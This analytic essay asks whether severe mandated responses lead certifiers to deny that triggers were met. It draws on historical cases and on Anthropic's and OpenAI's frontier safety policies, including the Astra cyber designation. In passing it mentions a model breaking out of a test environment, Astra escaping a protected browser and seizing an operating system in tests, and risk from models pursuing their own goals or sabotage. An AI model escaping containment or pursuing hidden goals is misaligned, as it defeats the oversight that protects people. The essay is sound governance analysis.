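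Solution attraction resembles the incentive of a rival who gains from a pause, but it doesn't require financial gain. Someone who has long believed that AI development should slow down has a reason to find the evidence for a trigger convincing, and a severe response gives them more of what they want. However, Kafka and colleagues measured how important or concerning people found an issue, and how much priority they thought it deserved. That is closer to asking whether an AI incident "materially increased" a risk than whether the incident took place. Two of the three researchers also wrote the original study, so this isn't an independent replication.

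The largest experiment on a closely related idea, *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial* (Stoetzer and Zimmermann, 2024), surveyed 4,000 American adults and found no evidence that people deny climate change to excuse their own selfish behaviour. The journal had accepted the study plan before any data were collected, so it would have published the result either way. This is an advantage in a field where striking results from small samples are easier to publish than null ones.

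In one experiment, about 800 people were each told that a climate charity would receive $20 unless they chose to keep the money. About 41 percent chose to keep it. A second group of about 800 could only divide the $20 between two climate charities, so they had nothing to excuse. Both groups then guessed how many climate scientists out of 100 doubt that human activity is the main cause of recent warming, and were paid for accuracy.

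The first group guessed slightly lower than the other, at 33.3 scientists compared with 35.6, whereas it should have guessed higher if people bend their beliefs to excuse themselves. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 5.3 fewer to 0.8 more, so any effect in the predicted direction is probably very small. About half of each group chose a video that disputed climate science, so the chance to keep the money did not make people more likely to choose it.

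The question about scientists could detect bias, since Republicans in the second group guessed about 13 higher than Democrats. Stoetzer and Zimmermann think either that people may not feel they need an excuse for harming the climate or that political identity may matter more than self-interest. The University of Bonn (2024) explains the second possibility by suggesting that some people define themselves partly by not believing in climate change. If something similar is true of AI, making a pause cheaper would do little to persuade people whose opposition to AI regulation is part of their identity.

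This failure counts against the idea that any selfish motive automatically distorts what people believe, but it is weaker evidence against the claim about AI triggers. The stake was tiny. The researchers paid only one participant in ten, and in these groups they then chose at random between paying for the decision about the $20 and paying for the guess. Keeping the money was therefore worth $1 on average, and even a perfect guess was worth only 20 cents. More importantly, participants guessed after deciding about the money, so a high guess could only make them feel better about a choice they had already made. A developer, by contrast, can avoid a pause by persuading a certifier to deny that a trigger has been met, so it has a reason to argue even if its staff privately believe all the evidence against them.

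Stoetzer and Zimmermann also note that most research on party loyalty and climate beliefs can't separate motivated reasoning from other ways of forming a belief, because researchers can't randomly assign people to a party. Campbell and Kay partly avoided this problem by randomly assigning the remedy. The experiments make it fairly likely that a disliked remedy can make people less willing to accept a problem, at least when the remedy has political associations. They offer much less support for the claim that a financial stake alone has this effect.

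### Juries at the Old Bailey

For most of the eighteenth century, a person convicted of theft in London could be hanged. In *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts*, Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018) examined whether this threat made juries less willing to convict. They used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, from 1772 to 1871, while England was greatly reducing its punishments.

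Policing, the crimes that came to court and public attitudes were changing at the same time as punishments, so comparing conviction rates before and after a punishment changed isn't enough to show its effect. Because Parliament abolished the death penalty for different crimes at different times, the researchers could use a method called *difference-in-differences*. It compares the change in convictions for crimes that had just stopped being capital with the change for other crimes over the same years.

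Suppose, with invented figures, that the conviction rate for one kind of theft rose from 60 to 72 percent after Parliament abolished the death penalty for it, while the rate for crimes whose punishment stayed the same rose from 60 to 64 percent. The 4-point rise for the other crimes would reflect a general increase in juries' willingness to convict, so the estimated effect of removing the death penalty would be the remaining 8 points. This assumes that the two conviction rates would otherwise have followed the same trend. The assumption would be wrong if, for example, Parliament chose to reform the crimes for which juries were already becoming harsher.

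Bindler and Hjalmarsson found that juries became more likely to convict when the punishment was less severe, both overall and across categories of crime. They described the effect as "large, significant and permanent". Its size differed between male and female defendants.

Their second test used the American Revolution, which suddenly stopped Britain from transporting convicts to its American colonies. In an earlier version of the study, *The Fall of Capital Punishment and the Rise of Prisons*, Hjalmarsson and Bindler describe the halt as temporary and unexpected. This makes it useful, because the change in punishment was unlikely to be a response to juries refusing to convict. Another draft of the paper adds a third test, the abolition of transportation in 1853.

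The wartime comparison is weaker than the one based on capital punishment, because the researchers could only compare verdicts before and after the change, and a war changes many other things. It also depends on the replacement punishment being milder than exile to America. Many men who would have been exiled went instead to prison ships on the Thames, where a large number died. Jurors may still have considered the ships a lesser punishment, but that isn't obvious.

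A change in punishment could also have changed which cases reached court. Victims brought most prosecutions themselves in this period, and some were reluctant to see a thief hang. If abolition encouraged them to prosecute more often, and in weaker cases, the conviction rate should have fallen. That would have hidden part of the effect that Bindler and Hjalmarsson found, so a change in the mix of cases probably doesn't explain their result.

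The jurors at the Old Bailey had no money at stake, and the simplest explanation for their verdicts is that the severity of the punishment affected them directly. The contest model leaves out this effect. In that model, a costlier response matters because the parties spend more on the dispute, but many Old Bailey defendants could spend hardly anything. Many had no lawyer, and until 1836 a defence lawyer could not address the jury in a felony trial. An AI certifier could likewise become reluctant to confirm a trigger when the response is a compute shutdown, even if the developer never hired a lobbyist.

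Some of that reluctance might be reasonable, since an impartial certifier may want stronger proof when a mistake would do more harm. But juries also misreported facts, which is harder to defend. Stealing goods worth 40 shillings or more from a house was a capital crime, and juries regularly convicted the thief but valued the goods at 39 shillings to avoid forcing an execution. The jurist William Blackstone called this "pious perjury". Under the invented rule described earlier, in which a developer must pause once a model's time horizon passes 40 hours, an evaluator would be doing the same by reporting 39 hours for a model that had passed 40.

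Bindler drew a similar conclusion about jurors in an article by the American Economic Association. She said jurors aren't supposed to base their verdicts on the punishment, but it influenced them anyway. Hjalmarsson added that police and prosecutors may also be less willing to enforce a penalty they think is disproportionate, which would weaken deterrence much as Andreoni argued.

The people a severe penalty was meant to protect sometimes reached the same view. In 1830, bankers from towns across the country petitioned Parliament to abolish the death penalty for forgery. They had good reason to want forgers punished, and they argued that the threat of hanging was preventing convictions. Their petition is a strong historical precedent for a safety coalition that asks for a milder response because it wants the response to happen.

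The rise in convictions after abolition doesn't show that verdicts became more accurate. Some of the additional people convicted were surely guilty, and earlier juries would have acquitted them to save their lives. Others may have been innocent, and earlier juries might have acquitted them for fear of hanging an innocent person. We can't tell from the verdicts alone how many were guilty. A milder response could likewise make an AI certifier more willing to confirm real triggers but less careful about rejecting false ones.

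The Old Bailey result also helps explain Baumann and Friehe's laboratory experiment, in which doubling a small penalty did not change how often people punished. Jurors who didn't want someone executed for stealing a coat were responding to a much larger difference in penalty. Perhaps the effect appears only when the response is shocking. If so, it would matter a great deal for shutdowns but hardly at all for incident reports.

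### Rwanda and Darfur

In 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority murdered at least half a million people, most of them members of the Tutsi minority, in about a hundred days. On 1 May, more than three weeks after the killing began, US Defense Department officials wrote a discussion paper on possible responses, including a call for an international investigation into violations of the Genocide Convention, a 1948 treaty whose members commit to preventing and punishing genocide.

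The officials advised their colleagues to be careful, writing that State Department lawyers were worried because a genocide finding "could commit USG [the US government] to actually 'do something'". They based this warning on what the finding might lead to, not on the strength of the evidence.

Ten years later, the United States had to decide whether the Sudanese government and its allied militias were committing genocide in the western region of Darfur. On 25 June 2004 the State Department's chief lawyer, William Taft, advised Secretary of State Colin Powell that a finding of genocide would have no immediate legal consequences for the United States, though it might have moral, political or policy consequences. The department then sent investigators to interview more than 1,100 refugees in Chad.

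On 9 September, Powell told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that genocide had been committed in Darfur and that "no new action is dictated by this determination".

The full record from 1994 doesn't fully fit the pattern that the two documents seem to suggest, in which officials avoided the word "genocide" when it would force them to act and used it once lawyers had told them that it wouldn't. On 21 May 1994, senior State Department officials, including the department's chief lawyer, sent Secretary of State Warren Christopher a memo about whether genocide had occurred in Rwanda. They told him that saying "acts of genocide" had occurred would have no particular legal consequences. They also warned that it could increase pressure on the United States to act, but they recommended saying it anyway.

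So the legal advice was much the same in both years, but the government still hesitated in 1994. By 10 June, the killers in Rwanda had murdered most of their victims. That day, a State Department spokeswoman would say only that acts of genocide had occurred. When a reporter asked her how many acts of genocide it takes to make genocide, she had no answer. Christopher said the same day that he had no hesitation in using the word "genocide" if there was any "particular magic" in it.

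Officials in 1994 probably feared political pressure more than a legal duty. An AI developer could likewise resist a finding that requires only a report if it expects the report to lead to a campaign for a shutdown.

Differences other than the cost of the finding could explain the two decisions. Eighteen American soldiers had died in a battle in Somalia in October 1993, and the Clinton administration was determined to stay out of another African conflict. By 2004, Rwanda had become a standard example of American failure. Religious and human rights groups were campaigning over Darfur, and Congress had already called the killings there genocide in July. Powell therefore risked political damage by not making the finding, a risk Christopher had largely escaped.

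It's also unclear whether Powell's finding was legally correct. A United Nations commission of inquiry reported in January 2005 that the Sudanese government had not pursued a policy of genocide, though it had committed crimes that might be no less serious. The International Criminal Court later issued an arrest warrant for Sudan's president that included genocide charges. Whether or not it was correct, Powell's finding was easy to make because it didn't require anyone to protect the people of Darfur.

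### The coup clause

Since the mid-1980s, Congress's annual spending laws have cut off most direct aid to a foreign government after a military coup against an elected leader. Congress later widened the rule to cover coups in which the military plays a decisive role. Aid can resume once the State Department certifies that an elected government has taken office. This trigger is easier to observe than most AI triggers, because coup leaders usually announce publicly that they have taken power.

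On 3 July 2013, Egypt's army removed Mohamed Morsi, the elected president, after huge protests against him. Egypt was receiving about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid. The Obama administration never formally determined whether a coup had taken place. Later in July, it said that the law did not require a determination and that making one was not in the national interest.

The administration left open whether the events in Cairo met the definition. It didn't have to show that they fell outside it, because the clause set no deadline for a decision. New York's RAISE Act has the same weakness if its clock starts only when the developer makes its own determination. In the contest model, parties have to spend resources to win, but a certifier with its own stake and no deadline can avoid an unwelcome finding by doing nothing.

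That October the administration held back deliveries of fighter jets, attack helicopters and other weapons to Egypt, along with $260 million in cash, so it was willing to impose part of the penalty. It seems to have resisted a finding that would have removed its power to choose which programmes to stop or when to restart them. This loss of control, as well as the money, made the full penalty severe.

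Niger's army overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum on 26 July 2023. The United States had roughly 1,000 troops and an important drone base in the country. American officials paused some aid in early August but avoided a formal finding of a coup while they tried to have Bazoum restored. On 10 October, after 76 days, the State Department concluded that a coup had taken place.

That delay has at least two reasonable explanations. Officials may have been putting off a costly finding, as the theory predicts, or they may have thought that threatening to cut aid would be more useful than cutting it while the coup might still be reversed. The finding was also less costly than it would have been ten years earlier, because Congress had recently let the Secretary of State waive the cut for individual programmes on national security grounds. American troops stayed in Niger after the finding until 2024,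 when the country's new rulers told them to leave.

Two other coups help to put these cases in perspective.

| Country | Date of coup | Time until the US finding | What the United States stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 1 February 2021 | 1 day | Little, since most aid did not go to the government |
| Gabon | 30 August 2023 | 54 days | A small aid programme |
| Niger | 26 July 2023 | 76 days | A large aid programme, and possibly its military bases |
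| Egypt | 3 July 2013 | No finding | About $1.3 billion a year in military aid, and influence over a close ally |

The four cases fall in the order the theory predicts, but they prove very little, and someone with a different theory could have picked four others. Gabon fits rather badly, because the finding there took almost as long as the one on Niger, although much less depended on it.

A better study would take every coup since the clause began and check whether the government took longer to make a finding when more aid was at risk. Even then, it would be very hard to work out how much of the delay was due to the aid. The United States gives the most aid to countries that it considers strategically important, and it would hesitate to insult the new rulers of such a country even if no aid depended on the word "coup".

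The Old Bailey study avoids this problem because Parliament changed the punishment while the crime remained the same. Nobody has a comparable experiment for governments. Egypt and Rwanda are famous cases partly because officials avoided an obvious finding. Historians and journalists give much less attention to routine findings that officials made promptly despite burdensome consequences, so a collection of well-known cases will make the effect look more common than it is.

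### Pakistan's nuclear programme, and two findings that were costly

In 1985, Congress passed the Pressler Amendment, which stopped aid to Pakistan unless the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted the aid to continue. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush nevertheless certified every year through 1989, despite strong intelligence that Pakistan was close to a bomb. The wording helped them, because a country that had made all the parts of a device but not assembled them arguably did not "possess" one. During most of those years, the United States needed Pakistan to get weapons to the Afghans fighting the Soviet army. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, and in October 1990 Bush declined to certify. Pakistan's programme had also advanced by then, so both the evidence and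 the incentive had changed. Cutting aid would now do less harm to the interests of the United States, which made the finding, though Pakistan stood to lose no less than before.

The 1990 refusal also shows that a heavy consequence doesn't always prevent a finding. The refusal ended more than half a billion dollars a year in aid and blocked the delivery of F-16 fighter jets that Pakistan had ordered.

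A clearer example came in 1998, under another American law. The Glenn Amendment required sanctions on any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers that detonated a nuclear device. The sanctions covered most aid, arms sales, government credit and loans from American banks to the country's government, and the president had no general power to waive them at the time. India tested nuclear weapons on 11 May, and on 13 May President Clinton made the finding that it had detonated a nuclear device. Pakistan tested its own weapons on 28 May, and Clinton made the same finding about Pakistan two days later.

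The sanctions were severe, and American exporters and banks would bear some of the cost. Yet there was almost no dispute over the finding. India's prime minister had announced the first tests himself, and seismometers around the world had recorded them. The legal test was whether a detonation had taken place, which left lawyers far less room for argument than the word "possess" did. In the terms of the contest model, the finding was almost entirely insensitive to argument.

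India's government also wanted the world to know that it had the bomb, whereas a developer whose model has broken out of a test environment would usually prefer that nobody knew. This limits the comparison with AI. The Glenn Amendment shows that a severe response can survive when the trigger is public and the wording is narrow, but not how to make a hidden trigger public.

The opposition then shifted to the sanctions themselves. American farmers stood to lose wheat sales to Pakistan, and in July 1998 Congress exempted credit for food exports. In October it gave the president power to waive many of the other sanctions for a year, and Clinton soon used it. Within six months of two prompt and accurate findings, the people who stood to lose money from the response had got much of it removed.

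## What Anthropic and OpenAI did at their own thresholds

An AI developer can change its voluntary safety policy far more easily than Congress could soften its sanctions on India and Pakistan, which took new legislation. The developer writes the policy, tests its own models, decides whether one has crossed a capability threshold and pays for whatever the policy then requires. Anthropic and OpenAI have each acted on such a threshold since the start of 2025, and an Anthropic employee has publicly described how the burden a finding would impose affected the people making it.

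### Anthropic's policy and its implied pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 as a set of if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough at something dangerous, such as helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to adopt a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic (2026) explained, when announcing the policy's third version, that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

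The policy implied that Anthropic would stop developing and deploying a model if the required safeguards weren't ready. But Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, that an escape clause in a footnote always made this pledge conditional. At first the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. From the policy's second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Many people still thought the pledge was binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

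### ASL-3, a cost Anthropic could bear

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that they pose little risk, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic treated this uncertainty as sufficient reason to act. Its new safeguards included classifiers, which check users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content.

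Anthropic later said it had done this "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, published a long account of its effects in February 2026. He describes a lot of tedious work. Staff had to make the classifiers run cheaply, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide on exemptions, and get partner companies to apply the same protections. But Anthropic could keep training and selling models in the meantime.

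Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard that month. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees under the control of a foreign government. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all state-compromised insiders and other sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision in its public log of changes. Karnofsky thinks it would have been unrealistic, in the time available, to stop a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing a model. He may well be right, but the change made the standard easier to meet just as it came into force. That is relevant to how much credit Anthropic deserves for a prompt finding.

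### Thresholds that could have forced a pause

The next thresholds were much more threatening to the company. A model would cross CBRN-4 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) by giving substantial help to a moderately well-funded state weapons programme. It would cross AI R&D-5 by dramatically accelerating AI progress.

Anthropic had said little about the safeguards it would need at these levels. According to Karnofsky, people generally understood that Anthropic would have to protect its models from theft by state-backed attackers. The research organisation RAND has described a security standard meant to stop the most capable of those attackers, and considers it "currently not possible" to achieve. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance a model would cross these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in that time unless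 Anthropic paused development, perhaps for years, or restricted its models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

Karnofsky reports "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". Staff also felt pressure to declare that the safeguards would be strong enough in time. A finding that a model had crossed either threshold could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic and, in his view, would have done the public little good. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

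This is the most direct evidence so far that people resist finding a trigger has been met more when the forced response is more severe. The same company applied the same policy to two kinds of threshold, and Karnofsky reports the pressure at the kind that could have forced a pause. However, he describes pressure to make a finding and gives no example of a finding that it changed. He also led the revision of the policy, and his account of how the old rule distorted people's judgement supports the case for replacing it, so he isn't a wholly disinterested source.

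Karnofsky noticed another effect, which the contest model leaves out. Staff had worked urgently towards ASL-3 because it was difficult but achievable. The ASL-4 goals were so daunting that the company could either gamble on long shots or improve its security a little at a time and hope that the requirements wouldn't apply soon. If other developers react the same way, a very severe response could discourage the preparation that would make it less severe.

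A lower threshold, AI R&D-4, complicates this account. A model would cross it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

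Anthropic did not find that Opus 4.6 had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, but it still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The finding would have required much the same work, so avoiding that work can't have been much of a motive for not making it. The finding would also have suggested that AI R&D-5 was getting closer, which might have made it less welcome, though Anthropic may simply have thought that the model fell short.

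### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026, two weeks after the decision on Opus 4.6.

| | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Implied pause, subject to the escape clause | No implied pause; Anthropic must explain its decision to continue |
| ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological risks | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
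| Protection against theft by state-level attackers | Required at a higher threshold | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI research | Two thresholds, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 | One threshold, close to the old AI R&D-5 |
| Reporting | Mainly documents about individual models | A Risk Report on its models every three to six months |

The new policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic doesn't treat as binding. Risk Reports cover models that Anthropic uses only internally if it thinks they add significantly to the risk from its public models. The policy requires outside review of a report only if the report concerns an extremely capable model and Anthropic has removed a significant amount from the public version.

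Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the higher requirements alone. It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to satisfy, but said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

Karnofsky argues that the change makes it easier to be honest about risk. Under the old policy, he says, staff would constantly have had to argue either that a model was below a threshold or that its safeguards met the required standard, because the alternative was a pause. A Risk Report only has to describe the risk, whatever it is. He expects staff to report bad news more readily when they haven't committed themselves to an excessive penalty for doing so.

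The contest model supports the same conclusion, but this remains a prediction. A frank Risk Report could lead to bad publicity, lost customers and new laws, so Anthropic still has a stake even though it removed its own penalty.

### The case for keeping the pledge

Critics can accept Karnofsky's account of the pressure and still oppose his response to it. People feel pressure over a finding only when it has consequences. A developer that stops work on its best model gives outsiders a strong reason to believe its warning, because it wouldn't give up the revenue lightly. Williams and Freund think a pause could have prompted other companies and governments to act, and that a Risk Report won't have the same effect if the company finds the risk unacceptably high but justifies deployment anyway. Colin Powell's finding on Darfur had the same weakness because it committed nobody to act.

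A developer that expects its next model to cross a threshold, and doesn't intend to pause, could falsely deny the crossing, invoke an escape clause or remove the pause from its policy beforehand. Development continues in all three cases, and removing the pause doesn't require anyone to make a doubtful claim about the model. When Anthropic dropped its pledge, its leaders thought a crossing was reasonably likely within two years. The new policy also abolished AI R&D-4, the threshold that Anthropic had just said was becoming hard to rule out.

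The timing is mixed evidence, though. Karnofsky began arguing for the revision in February 2025, before the ASL-3 activation and a year before the decision on Opus 4.6, so that decision can't have given him the idea. He thought that changing the policy early, with an explanation, would set a better example than abandoning it at the last possible moment. He admits that moment might have been fairly close.

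Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If Anthropic had used the escape clause to carry on, it would have had an incentive to argue that its model added little to the risk from rivals, even if that wasn't true. They concluded that being honest about constraints is better than retaining a commitment the company won't honour.

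Their conclusion depends on how likely Anthropic was to keep its word. Suppose a developer has promised a 12-month pause and there is a 10 percent chance that it would follow through. On average, that promise yields 1.2 months of pause, which is better than nothing. But in the other 90 percent of cases, the developer might deny that its model had crossed the threshold, and a government that would have acted on an honest warning might do nothing. Version 3.0 is probably preferable if governments would respond to frank reports, but if they would ignore anything short of a pause, it would be better to restore the pledge, even if it was unlikely to work.

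Karnofsky expects a long period in which a developer can neither show that its models are safe nor convince outsiders that they are dangerous. If Anthropic paused alone during that period, he thinks, it would look alarmist and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire people. He also believes that some companies close behind Anthropic would treat the pause as an opportunity, as the rival does in the contest model.

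Critics can also accept that no company can realistically pause alone and ask what Anthropic is doing about it. By Anthropic's own logic, the law should then make all of them pause, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic has done less to obtain stronger regulation than that logic requires. One commenter on Karnofsky's account had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments, but was sadder that Karnofsky seemed to be shirking responsibility for regulation. Anthropic's broader strategy is to build frontier models while setting an example of responsible practice for its rivals, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls that example "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

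Anthropic's example matters because 11 other companies had adopted similar policies by early 2026. Williams and Freund worry that some will use version 3.0 as an excuse to drop their own promises to pause, without adding Risk Reports or anything else to compensate.

### Anthropic's policy since version 3.0

Anthropic amended the policy three times in the following three months. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the AI research threshold refers to a doubling in the rate of progress in AI capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't meet it. It also made explicit that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require one. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. This partly answers the complaint that Anthropic assesses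 its own work.

In version 3.3, from 26 May, Anthropic revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic doesn't explain in its log summary whether the new threshold is easier or harder to cross. A reader who suspects the company of changing the threshold to suit itself would have to compare the old and new wording.

In its Roadmap, Anthropic promised to develop, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways round its classifiers at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. It completed this goal on 6 October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. That supports Karnofsky's view that people work well towards ambitious but achievable targets. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes'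 *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

In February, Karnofsky wrote that he didn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this one. Anthropic's six-week delay came nine months later, and the company also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. His prediction narrowly holds, because Anthropic slowed down without a trigger forcing it to. The company bore a substantial cost without having to find that a model had crossed a threshold.

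### What OpenAI's framework requires at Critical

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High in any field. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

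A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

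The word "specified" makes that much less severe than it sounds. Read literally, it would let OpenAI end the halt by writing down a standard, before building anything to meet it. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI commits to safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so a written standard wouldn't be enough by itself. OpenAI still sets the standard and decides whether it has met it. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, makes a recommendation that the company's leadership can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the decision.

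AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the second version as clearer than the first, but objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not state how confident it had to be in its safeguards. In practice, a developer must decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, and then whether the safeguards are good enough for work to continue. It can freely admit that a model is Critical if it expects to control the second decision.

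OpenAI had softened its rules before. Under the first version, it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). The second version allows it to release more dangerous models with adequate safeguards. It also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. To do so, OpenAI must admit the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and judge that the overall risk won't meaningfully increase. These conditions are more demanding than those in Anthropic's old escape clause, although OpenAI again decides whether it has met them.

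### The Astra designation

OpenAI's Astra was the first model to reach Critical. The decisions came within a month of one another, in the summer of 2026.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and paused Astra work that didn't meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, and that many Astra and cyber research workloads remained paused |
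| 28 August | Restarted a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Began to roll Astra out |

OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the morning after it reached its first conclusion, which it based on a few days of test results. The pause it announced still allowed work on Astra that met stricter rules on matters such as network access, isolation and monitoring.

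OpenAI also paused training for two weeks that summer, after the Hugging Face break-in in July, to strengthen its training systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* treats the break-in and the evidence about Astra as separate developments, and Astra played no part in the break-in. But the pause stopped some of Astra's training, so an outsider can't tell how much of the delay to Astra came from the Critical threshold and how much from the break-in.

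By 1 September the evidence that Astra had crossed the threshold was strong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In other tests run by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

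### Two ways to read the designation

One reading is that OpenAI made an honest finding despite heavy consequences for itself. It announced its doubts within a day, delayed parts of the development and release of its next leading model, and limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring adds a compute overhead of about 20 percent. If severe consequences always prevented admissions, a company under this much commercial pressure would have kept quiet or kept saying that its tests were inconclusive.

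The other reading is that OpenAI was willing to make the finding because it could meet the requirements in weeks. When OpenAI made the formal finding, there was almost nothing left for it to stop. The company had restarted the large training run four days before it designated Astra as Critical. It announced in the same post that Astra had crossed the threshold and that the safeguards were good enough, and it began the rollout two days later.

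The second reading fits the dates better. The framework's wording suggests a severe response, but a developer cares about the cost that remains when it makes the finding, and by 1 September OpenAI had already borne most of it. Anthropic likewise activated ASL-3 when it had workable safeguards. Neither case shows what a company would do if its model crossed a threshold and the company did not know how to make it safe.

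There are less flattering explanations for OpenAI's frankness. Astra's cyber skills are a selling point for customers who defend computer systems, and OpenAI planned to offer them those skills through a programme called Daybreak Blue. A developer might not mind the world knowing that its model is the best available at hacking, just as India did not mind being known as a nuclear power after its tests. The evidence may also have been hard to deny. The model had just taken over a secure operating system, and denial would be harder still if outside testers were about to examine it.

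The 25-day gap between the first announcement and the designation is also ambiguous. OpenAI says it used the time to gather evidence and strengthen its protections, as a careful company would. But a company that wanted to avoid a halt would also wait until its safeguards were ready before making the finding formal. Which explanation is right may make little practical difference if the company restricts risky work in the meantime, as OpenAI did, but it would matter a great deal if the company carried on as normal until it was ready to admit the problem.

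The pressure could also have moved to the finding that the safeguards were sufficient. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful cyber requests designed to trick it into helping, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, and OpenAI has other layers of protection to catch what the model doesn't refuse. Whether these safeguards are sufficient depends on how much confidence OpenAI requires, which its framework doesn't state. *Path to Astra* describes many safeguards but doesn't give a general Critical standard that outsiders could use to check them.

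When OpenAI wrote the second version of its framework, it expected to update it again before any model reached Critical. Astra seems to have reached Critical before that update. OpenAI said in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* on 18 August that a rewrite was in progress, but its September announcement still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes new safety reviews at each stage of a model's development, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a new framework by the start of December.

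The rewrite will be a good test of the critics' worry. OpenAI could replace the vague halt requirement with a definite standard, which would make the next finding harder to avoid. Or it could remove the requirement, having learned how close it came to applying. Because the framework is voluntary and both companies have separate documents for their legal duties, changing it wouldn't necessarily breach the document that California can enforce.

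### When a developer can afford "cannot rule out"

Anthropic, in May 2025, and OpenAI, on 7 August 2026, both acted because neither could show that its model was below a threshold. Under this approach, the developer bears the burden of proof and must respond even if the evidence is inconclusive.

The choice of burden of proof matters most when the tests are poor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer builds ten models and each has a 30 percent chance of having crossed a threshold. If a crossing must be proved before the developer has to respond, it responds to none of them and misses three dangerous models on average. If the developer must rule a crossing out to avoid responding, it responds to all ten, and on average seven of those responses are false alarms. Those seven would cost $140 million in total if the response is a set of extra safeguards at $20 million each time, or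 $6.3 billion if it is a pause at $900 million each time.

A developer can therefore accept "cannot rule out" as a trigger when the response imposes little burden, or when it expects to resolve the doubt quickly. Anthropic's experience with biology shows how long doubt can last. More than nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, and after a large randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, though it couldn't show that the risk was low either. If the policy had required a pause until Anthropic could rule out the danger, the pause would have lasted at least nine months, and more capable models would have needed testing by then.

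An impartial certifier could still want the strict rule. Under the formula for the standard of proof, acting on a 30 percent chance is worthwhile if the loss from a false alarm is less than about 43 percent of the loss that a justified response would avoid. A pause could easily pass that test if the danger were a pandemic. But a developer that counted only its own losses would be tempted to conclude that it could rule out the danger.

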